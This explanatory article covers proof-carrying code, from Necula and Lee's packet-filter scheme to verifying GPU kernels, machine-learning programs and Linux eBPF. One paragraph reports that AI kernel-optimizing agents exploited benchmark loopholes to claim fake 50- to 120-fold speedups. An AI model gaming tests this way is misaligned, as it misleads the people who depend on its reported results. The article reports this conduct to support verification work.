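# Proof-carrying code for GPU kernels and machine-learning programs

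## Background: checked proofs, GPUs and machine-learning programs

Proof-carrying code (PCC) is code delivered with a formal proof that it meets the receiver's safety policy. George Necula and Peter Lee, of Carnegie Mellon University, introduced the method in *Safe Kernel Extensions Without Run-Time Checking* (1996). The code producer, whom nobody has to trust, supplies the code and the proof. The code consumer checks the proof and runs the code. The consumer's safety policy is a formal statement of what the code may do and under what conditions the consumer will call it.

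Necula and Lee had in mind an operating-system kernel, the privileged core of an operating system, that accepts small routines from applications. A routine that inspects every arriving network packet has to be fast. It also runs inside the operating-system kernel, where one stray memory write can crash the whole machine.

A consumer in this position has several options. It can ask for a cryptographic signature, which shows who supplied the code. It can run the code in an interpreter, which is slow because it examines each instruction as it comes up. It can insert run-time checks, for instance before every write to memory, which slow down every run. It can analyse the code before running it without the producer's help, though for most questions about behaviour, no algorithm works on every program. Or it can ask the producer for a proof, check it once, and then run the code unmodified.

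A signature shows only where code came from. Necula's *Proof-Carrying Code* (1997) objected to this dependence on "personal authority" because trusted people make mistakes and sometimes act maliciously, and the compilers they write can contain errors or malicious code. Adam Chlipala of MIT gives an example in *Proof-Carrying Code in the Matrix*. A new maintainer took over event-stream, a popular JavaScript package, and slipped in a vulnerability that appeared only in rather specific circumstances involving bitcoin. Checking the code's origin would not have revealed the problem, because the code came from the package's maintainer.

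Run-time checks work no matter who wrote the code, but they slow it down. Chlipala also points out that a sandbox (a restricted environment for running code) that catches a program misbehaving can often only halt the program. PCC moves the hard work to the producer, who knows the code best and has to do the work only once. For the packet routines, Necula and Lee found that checking took 1 to 3 milliseconds, happened only once, and left no overhead afterward. They named producing the proof as the main practical difficulty.

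### Why a checker can be simple

A formal proof is a list of steps, each of which applies one rule from a fixed set. Suppose a program reads entry i of an array with 1,000 entries, where i is never negative, and a proof must show that the read is safe. The first line records that the code has just tested i < n. The second records the caller's promise that n ≤ 1,000. The third line, i < 1,000, follows from the first two by the rule for chaining inequalities. To check the third line, a proof checker only has to confirm that the first two have the form the rule requires.

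Finding a proof is harder than checking one. Someone has to work out which facts are relevant and, if the code contains a loop, come up with an invariant, a statement that stays true on every pass through the loop. No method always finds one.

A program computes a verification condition from the code. This is a logical formula whose truth implies that the code obeys the policy. The producer then sends a machine-checkable certificate, which is either a proof of that formula or the data needed to rebuild one. The proof checker accepts or rejects the certificate without searching for a proof.

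In this field, a component is trusted if an error in it would void the guarantee, whether or not anyone has good reason for confidence in it. The trusted computing base is the set of all such components. According to Necula, the consumer has to trust only the implementation of the checking algorithm and the soundness of its own safety policy. This slightly understates what must be trusted, since the processor must also behave as the policy's model of it assumes. The consumer still doesn't have to trust the producer, the producer's compiler or the tool that found the proof. A small checker is useful because people can read all of it.

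In a later textbook chapter, also called *Proof-Carrying Code*, Necula explains that the consumer must check that the proof uses only permitted rules, that it concerns the policy the consumer wants to enforce, and that it matches the code received. The last check protects against tampering. If someone alters the code on the way, the verification condition generally changes and the old proof no longer matches. In the few cases where it still matches, the altered code also obeys the policy.

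### A machine-learning job, from the top down

The packet routines were short pieces of machine code for a single processor. A machine-learning program passes through several forms before it reaches the hardware, and a proof about one form carries over to the next only if the translation is correct.

The host program, at the top, is the CPU code that allocates memory on the graphics processor (GPU), copies data there, starts work and waits for results. According to *Programming Model*, NVIDIA's guide to its CUDA platform for GPU computing, every application begins on the CPU, even if the GPU does nearly all the arithmetic.

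The mathematics of the job forms a computation graph, in which tensors (arrays of numbers) pass between operations. One layer of a neural network might multiply its input by a matrix of weights, add a vector of biases and replace negative results with zero. A compiler may merge the second and third operations so that the GPU doesn't have to write out the tensor between them and read it back.

Each operation, or merged group of operations, becomes a GPU kernel, a function that many GPU threads run at once. It shares only its name with an operating-system kernel. NVIDIA's *Understanding PTX, the Assembly Language of CUDA GPU Computing* describes a very small kernel that adds two vectors a and b of length n and stores the sum in c. Each thread computes its own position in the vectors, called index. If index is less than n, the thread sets c[index] to a[index] + b[index].

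The compiler turns this function into PTX, NVIDIA's documented virtual instruction set, which no processor executes directly. The guard becomes a comparison and a conditional jump to the end, and the addition becomes two loads, an add and a store. Either a separate program, ptxas, or the GPU driver then translates the PTX into machine code for a particular GPU. The driver does this when the application starts or first needs the code. NVIDIA's machine instructions differ between hardware generations, and this late translation lets old software run on new chips. The drawback for PCC is that a proof about PTX leaves the last translator in the trusted computing base.

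The guard shows how the layers depend on one another. It keeps every thread's index below n, but this protects memory only if the host program allocated at least n entries for each of the three vectors, and the GPU kernel's code alone can't show whether it did.

### Threads, barriers and collective operations

Suppose n is 1,000 and the host program launches the vector addition with 1,024 threads. A thread is one stream of execution, and here it adds one pair of numbers. On NVIDIA hardware, 32 threads form a warp and execute the same instruction together. In the last warp of this launch, eight threads pass the guard and do their additions, while the hardware masks off the 24 that fail it.

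Warps are grouped into thread blocks. With 256 threads to a block, the launch has four blocks of eight warps each. All the threads of a block run on the same multiprocessor, but different blocks may run at the same time or one after another, in any order. NVIDIA therefore requires, with some exceptions, that no thread depend on results from another block, a requirement that vector addition trivially meets.

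Matrix multiplication needs more cooperation between threads, because many of them use the same inputs. The threads of a block copy a piece of each matrix into shared memory, a small, fast store on the chip that the whole block can access. They then multiply the pieces and go on to the next. This is safe only with barriers, which are points that all the block's threads must reach before any of them continues. One barrier ensures that the pieces have arrived before any thread multiplies them, and another ensures that every thread has finished reading before any thread copies in the next pieces.

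If the second barrier is missing, one thread may overwrite a number that another thread has yet to read. This is a data race, which occurs when two accesses to the same memory location are unordered and at least one is a write. The result then depends on which thread accesses the location first.

Large training jobs use many GPUs, which coordinate through collective operations, communication steps that involve a group of devices. The most familiar is the all-reduce. If four GPUs hold the values 1, 2, 3 and 4 at the same position in a tensor, a summing all-reduce leaves each of them with 10 at that position. In training, each GPU can use its own share of the data to compute how the model's weights should change, and an all-reduce adds up these changes so that every copy of the model gets the same update. NVIDIA's *Collective Operations* requires every device to make the call with the same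 element count and data type. If one doesn't, the job may hang, crash or corrupt its data. The host programs determine whether the calls match, so inspecting a single GPU kernel won't reveal a mismatch.

### Who writes GPU kernels, and what tests miss

Human experts still write many GPU kernels by hand. Compilers generate others, such as the compiler for Triton, OpenAI's GPU programming language, which emits PTX. *SentryWard* (Wu, Vennam and colleagues, 2026) notes that AI agents now produce a growing share. *LARK* (Zhang, Nie and colleagues, 2026) reports that agents can write GPU kernels faster than experts can verify them.

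GPU kernels are usually tested rather than verified. A harness runs the new kernel and a reference version, typically in the PyTorch library, on a few random inputs, and accepts the new one if the outputs are close. KernelBench, a widely used benchmark of 250 such tasks, draws five random inputs, all of the same shape. *The Correctness Illusion in LLM-Generated GPU Kernels* (Sarkar, 2026) showed that tests of this kind can miss bugs. One bug was in a softmax, the operation that turns a row of scores into positive numbers that sum to one. GPU code often pads a row to a convenient length, and here the padding held zeros instead of minus infinity, so each padded slot added a spurious term to the sum. The bug appears in rows of width 3 but not in rows of width 256, which need no padding. It showed up in six of ten trials with shapes at the boundaries and in none of ten with regular shapes. Sarkar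 planted the bugs, following documented error patterns, so the experiment doesn't measure how often AI systems make them.

Shah and Shrestha (2026), in *A Contract-Grade Verifier for LLM-Generated GPU Kernels*, audited 2,638 machine-generated GPU kernels that had already passed their own system's harness. Of these, 39.5% failed at least one check that involves no numerical tolerance. In most of the failures, the input contained infinities or NaNs (the floating-point marker for an undefined result), and the kernel returned an ordinary number where the reference returned an infinity or a NaN. The programs' authors may never have meant to support such inputs, but each program was offered as a drop-in replacement for a PyTorch module that does propagate them. If the check on infinities and NaNs is excluded as too strict, the failure rate is 8.7%.

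Testing on more inputs would catch many of these errors, but it helps much less with timing errors. Zhang and colleagues' running example is a matrix multiplication in about 300 lines of PTX, written by a language model. They leave out the barrier that keeps the shared pieces from being overwritten too early. The faulty version can pass every test because the reads may always happen to finish first on a given GPU, even though PTX does not guarantee that order.

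Wu and colleagues found a bug of the same sort in FlashMLA, a library of GPU kernels for language models. The affected kernel passed all 1,534 of its test cases on an NVIDIA B200. When they added a delay before one of the reads, which a correct program should tolerate, 637 of the cases gave wrong outputs. Adding a barrier fixed the bug, and the library's developers confirmed it.

Another reason to treat an AI agent as an untrusted producer is that, even without malice, an agent optimizing for a test may find ways to pass it without doing the intended task. In *Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization*, Lange, Sun and colleagues (2025) report that their optimizing system achieved an average speedup of 3.13 times on 200 KernelBench tasks. Some of the programs had exploited loopholes in the tasks to reach fake speedups of 50 to 120 times, and the average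 fell to 1.49 times after the researchers removed the contaminated tasks.

### Three kinds of claim

A proof covers every input and schedule that its assumptions allow, which a test can't do. But Chlipala warns that a proof is only as good as the theorem it proves, and people have at least three quite different theorems in mind for machine-learning programs.

The first is that the code stays within its permissions. For example, it accesses only the memory the consumer has granted, and it eventually stops. Necula and Lee's packet routines came with proofs of this kind. A GPU kernel that fills its output with zeros could meet these requirements, whatever it was supposed to compute.

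The second claim is that the code computes the intended function. The usual form is an equivalence proof, which shows that two programs, such as a GPU kernel and its PyTorch reference, give the same output for every allowed input. Most such proofs use exact arithmetic, treating floating-point numbers as real numbers with no rounding or overflow. The second claim doesn't include the first. The theorem in *LARK* establishes that the right values end up in the output region, but its model of the GPU has unlimited memory, so the theorem can hold even if the kernel also writes outside the agreed regions. Zhang and colleagues state that they don't guarantee safety from out-of-bounds access.

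The two claims can also differ in how hard they are to prove. In *Proving LLM-Generated GPU Kernels Correct and Safe* (2026), two language models had to write GPU kernels along with proofs of equivalence and, separately, of thread safety. Claude Opus 5 proved equivalence on every problem, but neither model proved thread safety on all of them. The equivalence proofs concerned a sequential adaptation of each program, which leaves out the interaction between threads that makes GPU code hard to get right.

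The third claim is that the AI system behaves acceptably. Some researchers want to establish this claim by building AI hardware that runs a program only if it comes with a proof. Proofs of the first two kinds don't establish it. If a language model gives dangerous advice, a proof that its matrix multiplications are correct shows only that the hardware computed that advice accurately. The behaviour comes from the numbers in the weight matrices, and an equivalence proof holds for any numbers. To prove the third claim, someone would first have to define "acceptable" as a formula about what the system does, which is much harder than writing a bounds condition such as i < n.

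## How Necula and Lee's scheme works

Necula and Lee call the verification condition for a whole program its safety predicate. The producer computes this predicate and proves it. The consumer computes it again from the code it received and checks that the producer's proof is a valid proof of it.

The consumer's safety policy has three parts. The first is the verification-condition generator, a program that turns code into a formula. The second is a set of axioms and rules that determine which steps a proof may take. The third is a precondition, which states what the consumer guarantees every time it calls the code. A policy can also include a postcondition, which must be true when the code returns, for instance that the code has released a lock it took.

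### A policy for one table entry

In Necula and Lee's worked example, which they admit is somewhat contrived, an operating-system kernel keeps a table with an entry for each user process. Each entry consists of two eight-byte words, a tag and a data word. A process may install its own code to work on its entry, and the operating-system kernel calls that code with the entry's address in register r0. The code may read both words, but it may write the data word only if the tag isn't zero, and it may not access the rest of the table.

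The precondition puts this into logic:

```
r0 mod 2^64 = r0
∧ rd(r0) ∧ rd(r0 ⊕ 8)
∧ (sel(rm, r0) ≠ 0 ⇒ wr(r0 ⊕ 8))
```

The symbol ∧ means "and", and ⇒ means "implies". The predicate rd(a) means that it is safe to read the word at address a, and wr(a) means that it is safe to read or write it. The symbol rm stands for all of memory, and sel(rm, a) for the word at address a. The circled plus is the processor's 64-bit addition, in which a sum of 2^64 wraps around to zero. The first line means only that r0 holds a proper 64-bit value, but the proof will depend on it.

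The last line makes permission to write depend on what memory contains. Necula and Lee cite rules like this one as a reason to want more than a sandbox that only confines a program to a region of memory.

### The abstract machine and the generator

The rules so far define which addresses are safe. The policy's designer also defines what a program does with them, using an abstract machine, a simplified mathematical model of the processor. Necula and Lee modeled the DEC Alpha, a 64-bit processor of the time. The machine's state consists of the registers, the memory and a program counter, and each instruction has a rule that determines the next state.

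The generator has a matching rule for each instruction. In the table below, s and d are registers, x is a register or a constant, n is a constant, and Q is the condition that must hold just before the next instruction. upd(rm, a, v) stands for memory after writing v to address a.

| Instruction | What the abstract machine does | Condition that must hold beforehand |
|---|---|---|
| ADDQ s, x, d | sets d to s ⊕ x | Q, with s ⊕ x in place of d |
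| LDQ d, n(s) | if rd(s ⊕ n), loads the word at s ⊕ n into d | rd(s ⊕ n) ∧ Q, with sel(rm, s ⊕ n) in place of d in Q |
| STQ s, n(d) | if wr(d ⊕ n), stores s at address d ⊕ n | wr(d ⊕ n) ∧ Q, with upd(rm, d ⊕ n, s) in place of rm in Q |
| BEQ s, L | jumps to L if s = 0, otherwise continues | (s = 0 ⇒ the condition at L) ∧ (s ≠ 0 ⇒ Q) |
| RET | stops | the postcondition |

The main difference between the abstract machine and a real Alpha is the two "ifs" in the middle column, which are checks that the Alpha doesn't make. If a check fails, the abstract machine has no rule to apply and gets stuck. A program is safe if it never gets stuck. The proof shows that every check would succeed, so the real processor can skip the checks and still behave exactly as the abstract machine does.

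Necula and Lee deliberately left the cache, the pipeline, timing and interrupts out of the model, because a complete description of the Alpha would be extremely complex and hard to trust. A proof about this machine therefore guarantees nothing about anything the model omits. The model also runs one instruction at a time, so a GPU kernel needs a different model.

The conditions in the right-hand column come from substitution. If r1 must be at most 10 after an instruction that sets r1 to r0 + 8, then r0 + 8 must be at most 10 before that instruction. The generator applies this reasoning from the last instruction back to the first. Necula and Lee based this technique on the verification conditions Robert Floyd described in 1967.

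### Seven instructions, worked backwards

The example program adds one to the data word if the tag permits it. The table, which is meant to be read from the bottom up, shows the condition before each instruction, omitting parts that are trivially true. The circled minus is 64-bit subtraction.

| Line | Instruction | Purpose | Condition before the instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | ADDQ r0, 8, r1 | put the data word's address in r1 | rd(r0 ⊕ 8) ∧ rd(r0 ⊕ 8 ⊖ 8) ∧ (sel(rm, r0 ⊕ 8 ⊖ 8) ≠ 0 ⇒ wr(r0 ⊕ 8)) |
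| 2 | LDQ r0, 8(r0) | load the data word into r0 | rd(r0 ⊕ 8) ∧ rd(r1 ⊖ 8) ∧ (sel(rm, r1 ⊖ 8) ≠ 0 ⇒ wr(r1)) |
| 3 | LDQ r2, −8(r1) | load the tag into r2 | rd(r1 ⊖ 8) ∧ (sel(rm, r1 ⊖ 8) ≠ 0 ⇒ wr(r1)) |
| 4 | ADDQ r0, 1, r0 | add one to the data | r2 ≠ 0 ⇒ wr(r1) |
| 5 | BEQ r2, L1 | skip the store if the tag is zero | r2 ≠ 0 ⇒ wr(r1) |
| 6 | STQ r0, 0(r1) | write the data back | wr(r1) |
| 7 | L1: RET | return | true |

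The policy has no postcondition, so line 7 requires nothing. The store on line 6 requires the address in r1 to be writable. The branch on line 5 weakens this requirement, because the program reaches the store only if r2 isn't zero. Line 4 changes r0, which the condition doesn't mention, so the condition doesn't change. Line 3 loads the tag, so the generator adds the requirement that the tag be readable and replaces r2 with the word at r1 ⊖ 8. Line 2 adds a requirement for another read. Line 1 sets r1 to r0 ⊕ 8, and after that substitution every requirement is about the registers and memory as they were when the operating-system kernel made the call.

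The safety predicate is that, for all values of the registers and all states of memory, the precondition implies the condition on line 1. In the proof, the first requirement, rd(r0 ⊕ 8), comes directly from the precondition. Since r0 ⊕ 8 ⊖ 8 equals r0, the second requirement is rd(r0), which the precondition also contains. For the third, if the tag isn't zero, the precondition supplies wr(r0 ⊕ 8).

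Adding 8 to an ordinary integer and then subtracting 8 always gives back the original number, but in 64-bit arithmetic, 2^64 + 5 would come back as 5. The rule that lets a proof cancel the two operations therefore requires evidence that the original number was a valid register value. The odd first line of the precondition provides that evidence.

Necula and Lee made the program slightly awkward on purpose. It loads and increments the data before checking whether it may write the result, which suits the Alpha's pipeline, and it overwrites r0 halfway through. Neither causes a problem, because the substitutions trace every address back to its origin. Without line 5, the last requirement would become an unconditional wr(r0 ⊕ 8). The precondition guarantees this only when the tag isn't zero, so the producer could not prove it.

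### The safety theorem

Necula and Lee's safety theorem connects the formula about r0 to the behavior of the running program. Suppose the policy's rules prove the safety predicate, and the program starts in a state that satisfies the precondition. Then every state the abstract machine reaches is either a return with the postcondition true or a state from which the machine can take another step. A failed check on a load or store would leave the machine stuck, so the theorem rules out such failures.

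Necula gives the argument for a slightly different version of the machine, one instruction at a time. He assumes that the current instruction's condition is true in the current state. If the instruction is a load, its condition requires the address to be readable, so the machine can perform the load. The rest of the condition is the next instruction's condition with the loaded value substituted in, so the next condition will be true after the load. The same reasoning applies to the other instructions. The precondition and the proof together make the first condition true, so the corresponding condition is true in every later state.

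The theorem holds only if the precondition does, so the consumer checks the proof once but must satisfy the precondition every time it calls the code. If the operating-system kernel put the wrong address in r0, the proof would still be valid, but it would not guarantee that the call was safe.

The theorem also applies to the generator's mathematical definition, but the consumer runs a program that implements it, and that program could have bugs. Appel asked who verifies the verifier in *Foundational Proof-Carrying Code*, and Klein and Nanz, with colleagues in Munich, gave a machine-checked proof that a generic generator is sound.

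### Checking a proof by checking types

Necula and Lee wrote their proofs in the Edinburgh Logical Framework (LF), a small typed language for describing logics. Many programming languages have a type checker that rejects a program that passes text to a function expecting a number. LF uses the same mechanism to reject invalid proofs.

Each formula P gets a type, pf P, and the expressions of that type are the proofs of P. Each rule of the logic becomes a function. The function for the rule "from P and R, conclude P ∧ R" takes an expression of type pf P and one of type pf R, and returns an expression of type pf (P ∧ R). A whole proof is one expression built from such functions, and its type identifies the statement it proves. *A Trustworthy Proof Checker* (2003) calls this the judgments-as-types principle.

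Proofs often make temporary assumptions, such as the table-entry proof's assumption that the tag isn't zero. In LF, a proof of P ⇒ R is a function that turns any proof of P into a proof of R, and the assumption is the function's argument. If a producer tried to cheat by using the assumption outside the function, the variable would be out of scope and the type checker would reject the proof.

Suppose a producer tries to pass off permission to read as permission to write. It would have to build an expression of type pf (wr(r0 ⊕ 8)) from one of type pf (rd(r0 ⊕ 8)). The consumer's list of rules has no function that does this, so the expression won't type-check.

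Checking proofs by checking types only works if the types match the logic. Necula proved that, in a fragment of LF large enough for these proofs, the expressions of type pf P in a standard form correspond one to one with the proofs of P. Checking full LF requires deciding whether two types are equal by definition, which can take exponential time in the worst case. The fragment is faster to check because it replaces this step with a simpler, local computation.

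Necula and Lee's type checker was about five pages of C code, and it checked the table-entry proof in 1.4 milliseconds. They thought it was simple enough that a programmer who distrusted their version could write their own. To enforce a different policy, a consumer keeps the same checker and supplies a different list of rules.

### What happens if someone alters the package

The consumer receives a file called a PCC binary, which contains the machine code, a table for rebuilding the LF expression, and the encoded proof. The consumer extracts the code, runs its own generator on it with its own precondition, and uses the type checker to check whether the expression has the type pf of the resulting predicate. If the consumer relied on the producer to supply the predicate, the producer could send dangerous code with a valid proof about some other program. Felty (2002), in *An Introduction to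 Proof-Carrying Code*, gives this as a reason for having the generator on the consumer's side.

If an attacker changes line 6 of the example to store to 8(r1) instead of 0(r1), the store targets the address just past the entry. The safety predicate then requires wr(r0 ⊕ 8 ⊕ 8), so the old proof no longer matches. The attacker can't write a new proof because the precondition contains nothing about that address.

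If the attacker changes line 4 to add 1,000 instead of 1, the safety predicate stays the same, because nothing on that line required a safety check. The old proof still passes, and the consumer runs the altered code. The process gets the wrong number, but the operating-system kernel is exactly as safe as before, because the policy never restricted which number a process may write in its own data word.

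If someone alters the proof instead, it will probably fail the check. If it passes, it is another valid proof of the same predicate and works just as well. Necula and Lee call their binaries "completely tamper-proof", which is fair from the consumer's side. But Felty points out that altered code that passes may not do what its author intended. Anyone who cares about that also needs a signature, or a policy that specifies what the code should compute.

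### The packet-filter experiment

Necula and Lee's main test used the packet routines, known as packet filters, which decide whether an application wants each incoming packet. Their policy followed the one already used by the BSD Packet Filter (BPF), the standard interpreter for such routines. It had four parts:

- The filter may read only the packet and a small scratch area.
- It may write only to the scratch area.
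- All branches go forward.
- The filter leaves alone the registers that its caller expects to find unchanged.

The third rule guarantees that the filter stops, since a program that only moves forward must reach its end. The fourth needs no proof, because the abstract machine provides only registers that the filter is allowed to change.

The precondition supplies the packet's address, its length and the address of the 16-byte scratch area. It guarantees that the packet is at least 64 bytes long, the minimum for Ethernet, and that the packet and the scratch area don't overlap. It also guarantees that a filter may read an eight-byte word at every offset that is a multiple of eight and less than the packet's length. In a 65-byte packet, for example, offset 64 qualifies, so the operating-system kernel must make the seven bytes after the packet's end readable too.

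Necula and Lee wrote four filters by hand in Alpha assembly language and measured them on a 175 MHz workstation.

| Filter | Packets it accepts | Instructions | Binary size (bytes) | Checking time (ms) | Memory for checking (KB) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | all IP packets | 8 | 385 | 0.78 | 5.5 |
| 2 | IP packets from one network | 15 | 516 | 1.07 | 8.7 |
| 3 | IP or ARP packets between two networks | 47 | 1,024 | 2.35 | 24.6 |
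| 4 | TCP packets for one port | 28 | 814 | 1.71 | 15.1 |

ARP matches network addresses to hardware addresses, and TCP carries most web traffic. The proofs were about three times as large as the code. The whole package was still a kilobyte at most, but that ratio would be a nuisance for a large program.

Writing the filters by hand allowed some aggressive optimization. The position of the port number in a TCP packet depends on the length of the IP header. The packet stores that length in four bits of one byte, in units of four bytes. The obvious code extracts the byte, masks off the other bits, multiplies by four and adds 16. Filter 4 loads eight bytes at once, shifts them right by 46 places, masks with 60 and adds 16, which gives the same answer in fewer steps. With a proof that such code stays in bounds, nobody has to rely on the programmer's assurance.

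The researchers then ran the filters on a trace of 200,000 packets from a busy Ethernet network at Carnegie Mellon, against filters made safe in other ways. BPF interprets the filter and checks its memory accesses as it goes. Software fault isolation (SFI) inserts run-time checks into the machine code. The third rival was a filter written in the safe part of Modula-3, a language whose compiler adds bounds checks where it can't show that they are unnecessary. The proof-carrying filters were the fastest per packet, but they had to pay for the proof check first. For Filter 4, that cost had paid for itself after:

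- 1,200 packets against BPF
- 10,500 packets against Modula-3
- 28,000 packets against SFI

The network carried about 1,000 packets a second on average, so even the slowest of these paybacks took about half a minute.

These comparisons don't all measure the same thing. The BPF filters were about ten times slower than the PCC filters, mostly because they were interpreted. The gap with Modula-3 partly reflects the difference between a good assembly programmer and a compiler, but the proof also helped. Modula-3's type system couldn't express the fact that every packet has at least 64 bytes, so the compiler kept checks that a proof could make unnecessary. The comparison with SFI is the cleanest, because Necula and Lee inserted the run-time checks into the same hand-written filters. PCC was about 25% faster than SFI. This comparison still isn't exact, because they let the SFI filters read anywhere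 in the 2,048-byte block that held the packet, while the other filters followed a stricter rule. They made all the measurements offline, not inside a live operating-system kernel.

Necula and Lee also produced proofs for the SFI filters, using a precondition that made the whole block readable. These proofs were about as large as the others and took about as long to check. So a producer can combine run-time checks with proofs by inserting a check where a proof would be hard and then proving that the check works.

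### Loops need supplied invariants

The packet filters had no loops, which made their conditions much easier to generate. In code that only branches forward, the generator can start at the end and reach the beginning in a single pass. In a loop, the condition at the top depends on the condition at the bottom, which depends on the condition at the top because the code jumps back there. The generator usually can't avoid this circularity by unrolling the loop, because it can't determine how many times the loop will run.

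Necula's 1997 paper illustrates the scheme with a function that adds up a list. Each element is either an integer or a pair of integers, so a list containing 2 and the pair (3, 4) gives 9. In memory, the empty list is the number zero. Any other list is the address of a two-word cell, whose first word points to an element and whose second points to the rest of the list. The function is hand-written assembly code that extends the run-time system of a compiler for Standard ML, a type-safe language. The policy requires the function to follow that compiler's data layout.

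The register l holds the remaining list, and the register acc holds the running total. The precondition is that l is a list, and the postcondition is that the result is an integer. At the top of the loop, the producer writes the invariant that l is a list and acc is an integer.

When the generator reaches an invariant while working backwards, it uses the invariant as the condition at that point and stops. It then requires each invariant to imply the condition computed for the next instruction. This splits the loop into loop-free pieces. For the list function, two statements remain to prove.

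The first covers entry to the loop. The code has just set acc to zero, so the producer has the easy task of showing that if l is a list, then l is a list and zero is an integer.

The second statement covers one pass through the loop. It assumes that l is a list and acc is an integer. If l is zero, the code leaves the loop and returns acc, which must be an integer and is one by assumption. If l isn't zero, the code reads the cell and the element, so all those addresses must be readable. It then returns to the top of the loop with the rest of the list in l and a new total in acc, and the invariant must hold for these new values. By one of the policy's typing rules, if l is a list and isn't zero, then both words of its cell are readable, the first is an element and the second is a list. A similar rule covers the elements, and under another the sum of two integers is an integer. Together these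 rules give everything the second statement requires.

The consumer doesn't have to trust the producer's invariant, because a bad one leaves the producer without a proof and does the consumer no harm. If the producer wrote only that acc is an integer, the second statement would require l to be readable with no assumption about what l is, so it would have no proof. If the producer wrote something too strong, for instance that l is never zero, the first statement would fail, because a caller may pass an empty list.

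Finding a good invariant can be fiddly. Felty's lecture uses simpler lists, which hold only integers and begin with a tag that is 0 if the list is empty and 1 if it isn't. The code keeps zero in register r3 and compares the tag with r3 to decide whether to stop. Her invariant therefore has to include r3 = 0. Otherwise, a tag that differs from r3 could still be 0, and there might be nothing further to read. Someone writing the function in a high-level language wouldn't think to include this condition, because r3 doesn't exist there.

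Necula and Lee's 1996 experiments included one program with a loop, a routine that computes the checksum of an IP header. It had 39 instructions, eight of them in the core loop, and ran twice as fast as the standard C version in the workstation's operating system. The binary was 1,610 bytes and the proof took 3.6 milliseconds to check. Their system could not find the loop's invariants, so Necula and Lee wrote them by hand.

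### Generating the proofs

Necula and Lee's theorem prover, which they called "admittedly a toy", took about 5 to 10 seconds to prove a packet filter safe, thousands of times longer than the checker took to confirm the result. When the prover couldn't finish a proof, a programmer had to help, mostly by adding facts about arithmetic, such as that a number greater than zero is also greater than or equal to zero. The prover stored these additions, and eventually handled most practical packet filters without help.

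Each new fact was an axiom, though, which the consumer has to accept before it will accept any proof that uses it. A false axiom could allow a proof that unsafe code is safe. Necula conceded that the arithmetic rules had grown "a bit haphazardly". That is tolerable when the same people write the prover and the checker, but for many consumers to accept proofs from many producers, they will have to agree on one set of rules.

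The condition to be proved can also become very large. The rule for a branch includes the conditions for both paths, so if the paths later rejoin, the condition for the shared code appears twice. Twenty such branches in a row could produce about a million copies. Necula and Lee hadn't run into this in practice, perhaps because such programs are hard to write by hand. An invariant placed where the paths rejoin prevents this duplication, so invariants can be useful even in code without loops.

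No algorithm can decide every safety predicate, but the producer, unlike someone verifying a fixed program, can change the code to make the proof easy. If it can't prove that an array index is in bounds, it can add a test, and the branch rule then lets the proof assume that the index is in bounds wherever the test succeeds. The test makes the program slightly slower. Necula and Lee never needed to add such tests for their examples.

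Their examples were very small, and Necula thought it unlikely that searching for proofs after the fact would scale to programs of realistic size. Having the compiler produce the proof was more promising. In a type-safe language, a program's types already provide the reasons its memory accesses are safe, but compilers usually discard this information when they generate machine code. A certifying compiler would keep it and transform the proof in step with the program. In 1997 Necula's certifying compiler worked only for a small imperative language, and extending the method to all of Standard ML looked like "quite a daunting task".

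## Smaller trusted checkers, from typed assembly to the Linux kernel

Within a year, Necula and Lee had a certifying compiler for a more practical language, a type-safe subset of C. *The Design and Implementation of a Certifying Compiler* (1998) describes the compiler, which produces optimized Alpha code, and a certifier that either proves the code safe or shows where it may break the type rules. The compiler supplies the loop invariants, so nobody has to write them, and its code was about as fast as that of the standard C compilers. The drawback is a less flexible policy, because such a compiler can prove only what its source language guarantees. Here that is type safety, which doesn't cover a rule like the one that made write permission depend on a table entry's tag.

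Typed assembly language needs no separate proof. Greg Morrisett and colleagues introduced it the same year in *From System F to Typed Assembly Language*. The compiler labels each block of code with the types that the registers must have when the program jumps there, for instance that r1 holds an integer and r2 the address of a pair of integers. A type checker goes through each block once and confirms that the registers have the right types at every jump. The labels serve as Necula's invariants do, and checking them is simple and fast. But the type system is built into the checker, so a consumer who wants a different policy needs a different type system, which someone must also prove sound.

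Both approaches leave the consumer trusting a good deal of theory. In Necula's list example, the rule that both words of a nonempty list's cell are readable was an axiom. Andrew Appel's foundational PCC removes such rules from the trusted computing base. The consumer starts with a general-purpose logic and a definition of what each processor instruction does, and counts code as safe if it never gets stuck. "List" is defined in terms of the contents of memory, and the producer has to prove the rule about cells as a theorem. The consumer no longer has to trust a verification-condition generator either, because the proof is directly about the machine. *A Trustworthy Proof Checker* describes a trusted computing base of less than 2,700 lines, about a tenth of what other PCC systems needed. However, producers had far more to prove, and researchers took years to find definitions that could handle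 recursive types and changing memory.

### An analyzer inside Linux

In Linux, the code consumer does nearly all the work of establishing safety. Its eBPF system, a descendant of the packet-filter interpreter that Necula and Lee used as a baseline, lets users load small programs into the running kernel for networking, monitoring and security. The programs arrive as bytecode with no proof, so an analyzer called the verifier must establish that each one accesses memory safely and terminates. Linux then compiles the program to machine code. Fink (2026), in *Proof-Carrying Verification for eBPF*, points out that Linux therefore doesn't have to trust the compiler that produced the bytecode, or anything else outside the kernel. However, the verifier has to reconstruct invariants that the compiler may have had and discarded.

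The verifier follows the program's possible paths. For each register, it tracks an interval of possible values and whether each bit is 0, 1 or unknown. This takes a lot of code. Nelson, Wang and Torlak (2021) report in *A proof-carrying approach to building correct and flexible in-kernel verifiers* that the verifier had about 10,000 lines and was growing, with ten catalogued vulnerabilities that year.

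They work through an older bug, from 2018. A program sets r2 to 2 and shifts it left by 31 bits, which gives 2^32. The next instruction shifts r2 right by 31 bits but uses only the low 32 bits, which are all zero, so r2 becomes 0. The verifier shifted first and then truncated the result to 32 bits, so it computed r2 as 2. The program then subtracts 2, adds r2 to the address of an eight-byte array, and writes a byte there. The verifier approved a write to the start of the array, but the actual write lands two bytes before it.

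The verifier also rejects safe programs. Nelson and colleagues give an example that copies r2 into r1, checks that r1 is less than 8, and uses r2 as an index into an eight-byte array. The verifier used to reject this program because it applied the bound only to r1. Linux developers fixed the problem by making the verifier track which registers are equal, but every such improvement adds code that could contain mistakes.

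Researchers can check the verifier's reasoning. In *Fixing Latent Unsound Abstract Operators in the eBPF Verifier of the Linux Kernel* (2024), Shachnai, Vishwanathan and colleagues found that some of the operations the verifier uses to track values were wrong in isolation, though a later shared step corrected them. Such work makes the verifier safer, but it doesn't help developers whose safe programs are rejected.

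### ExoBPF

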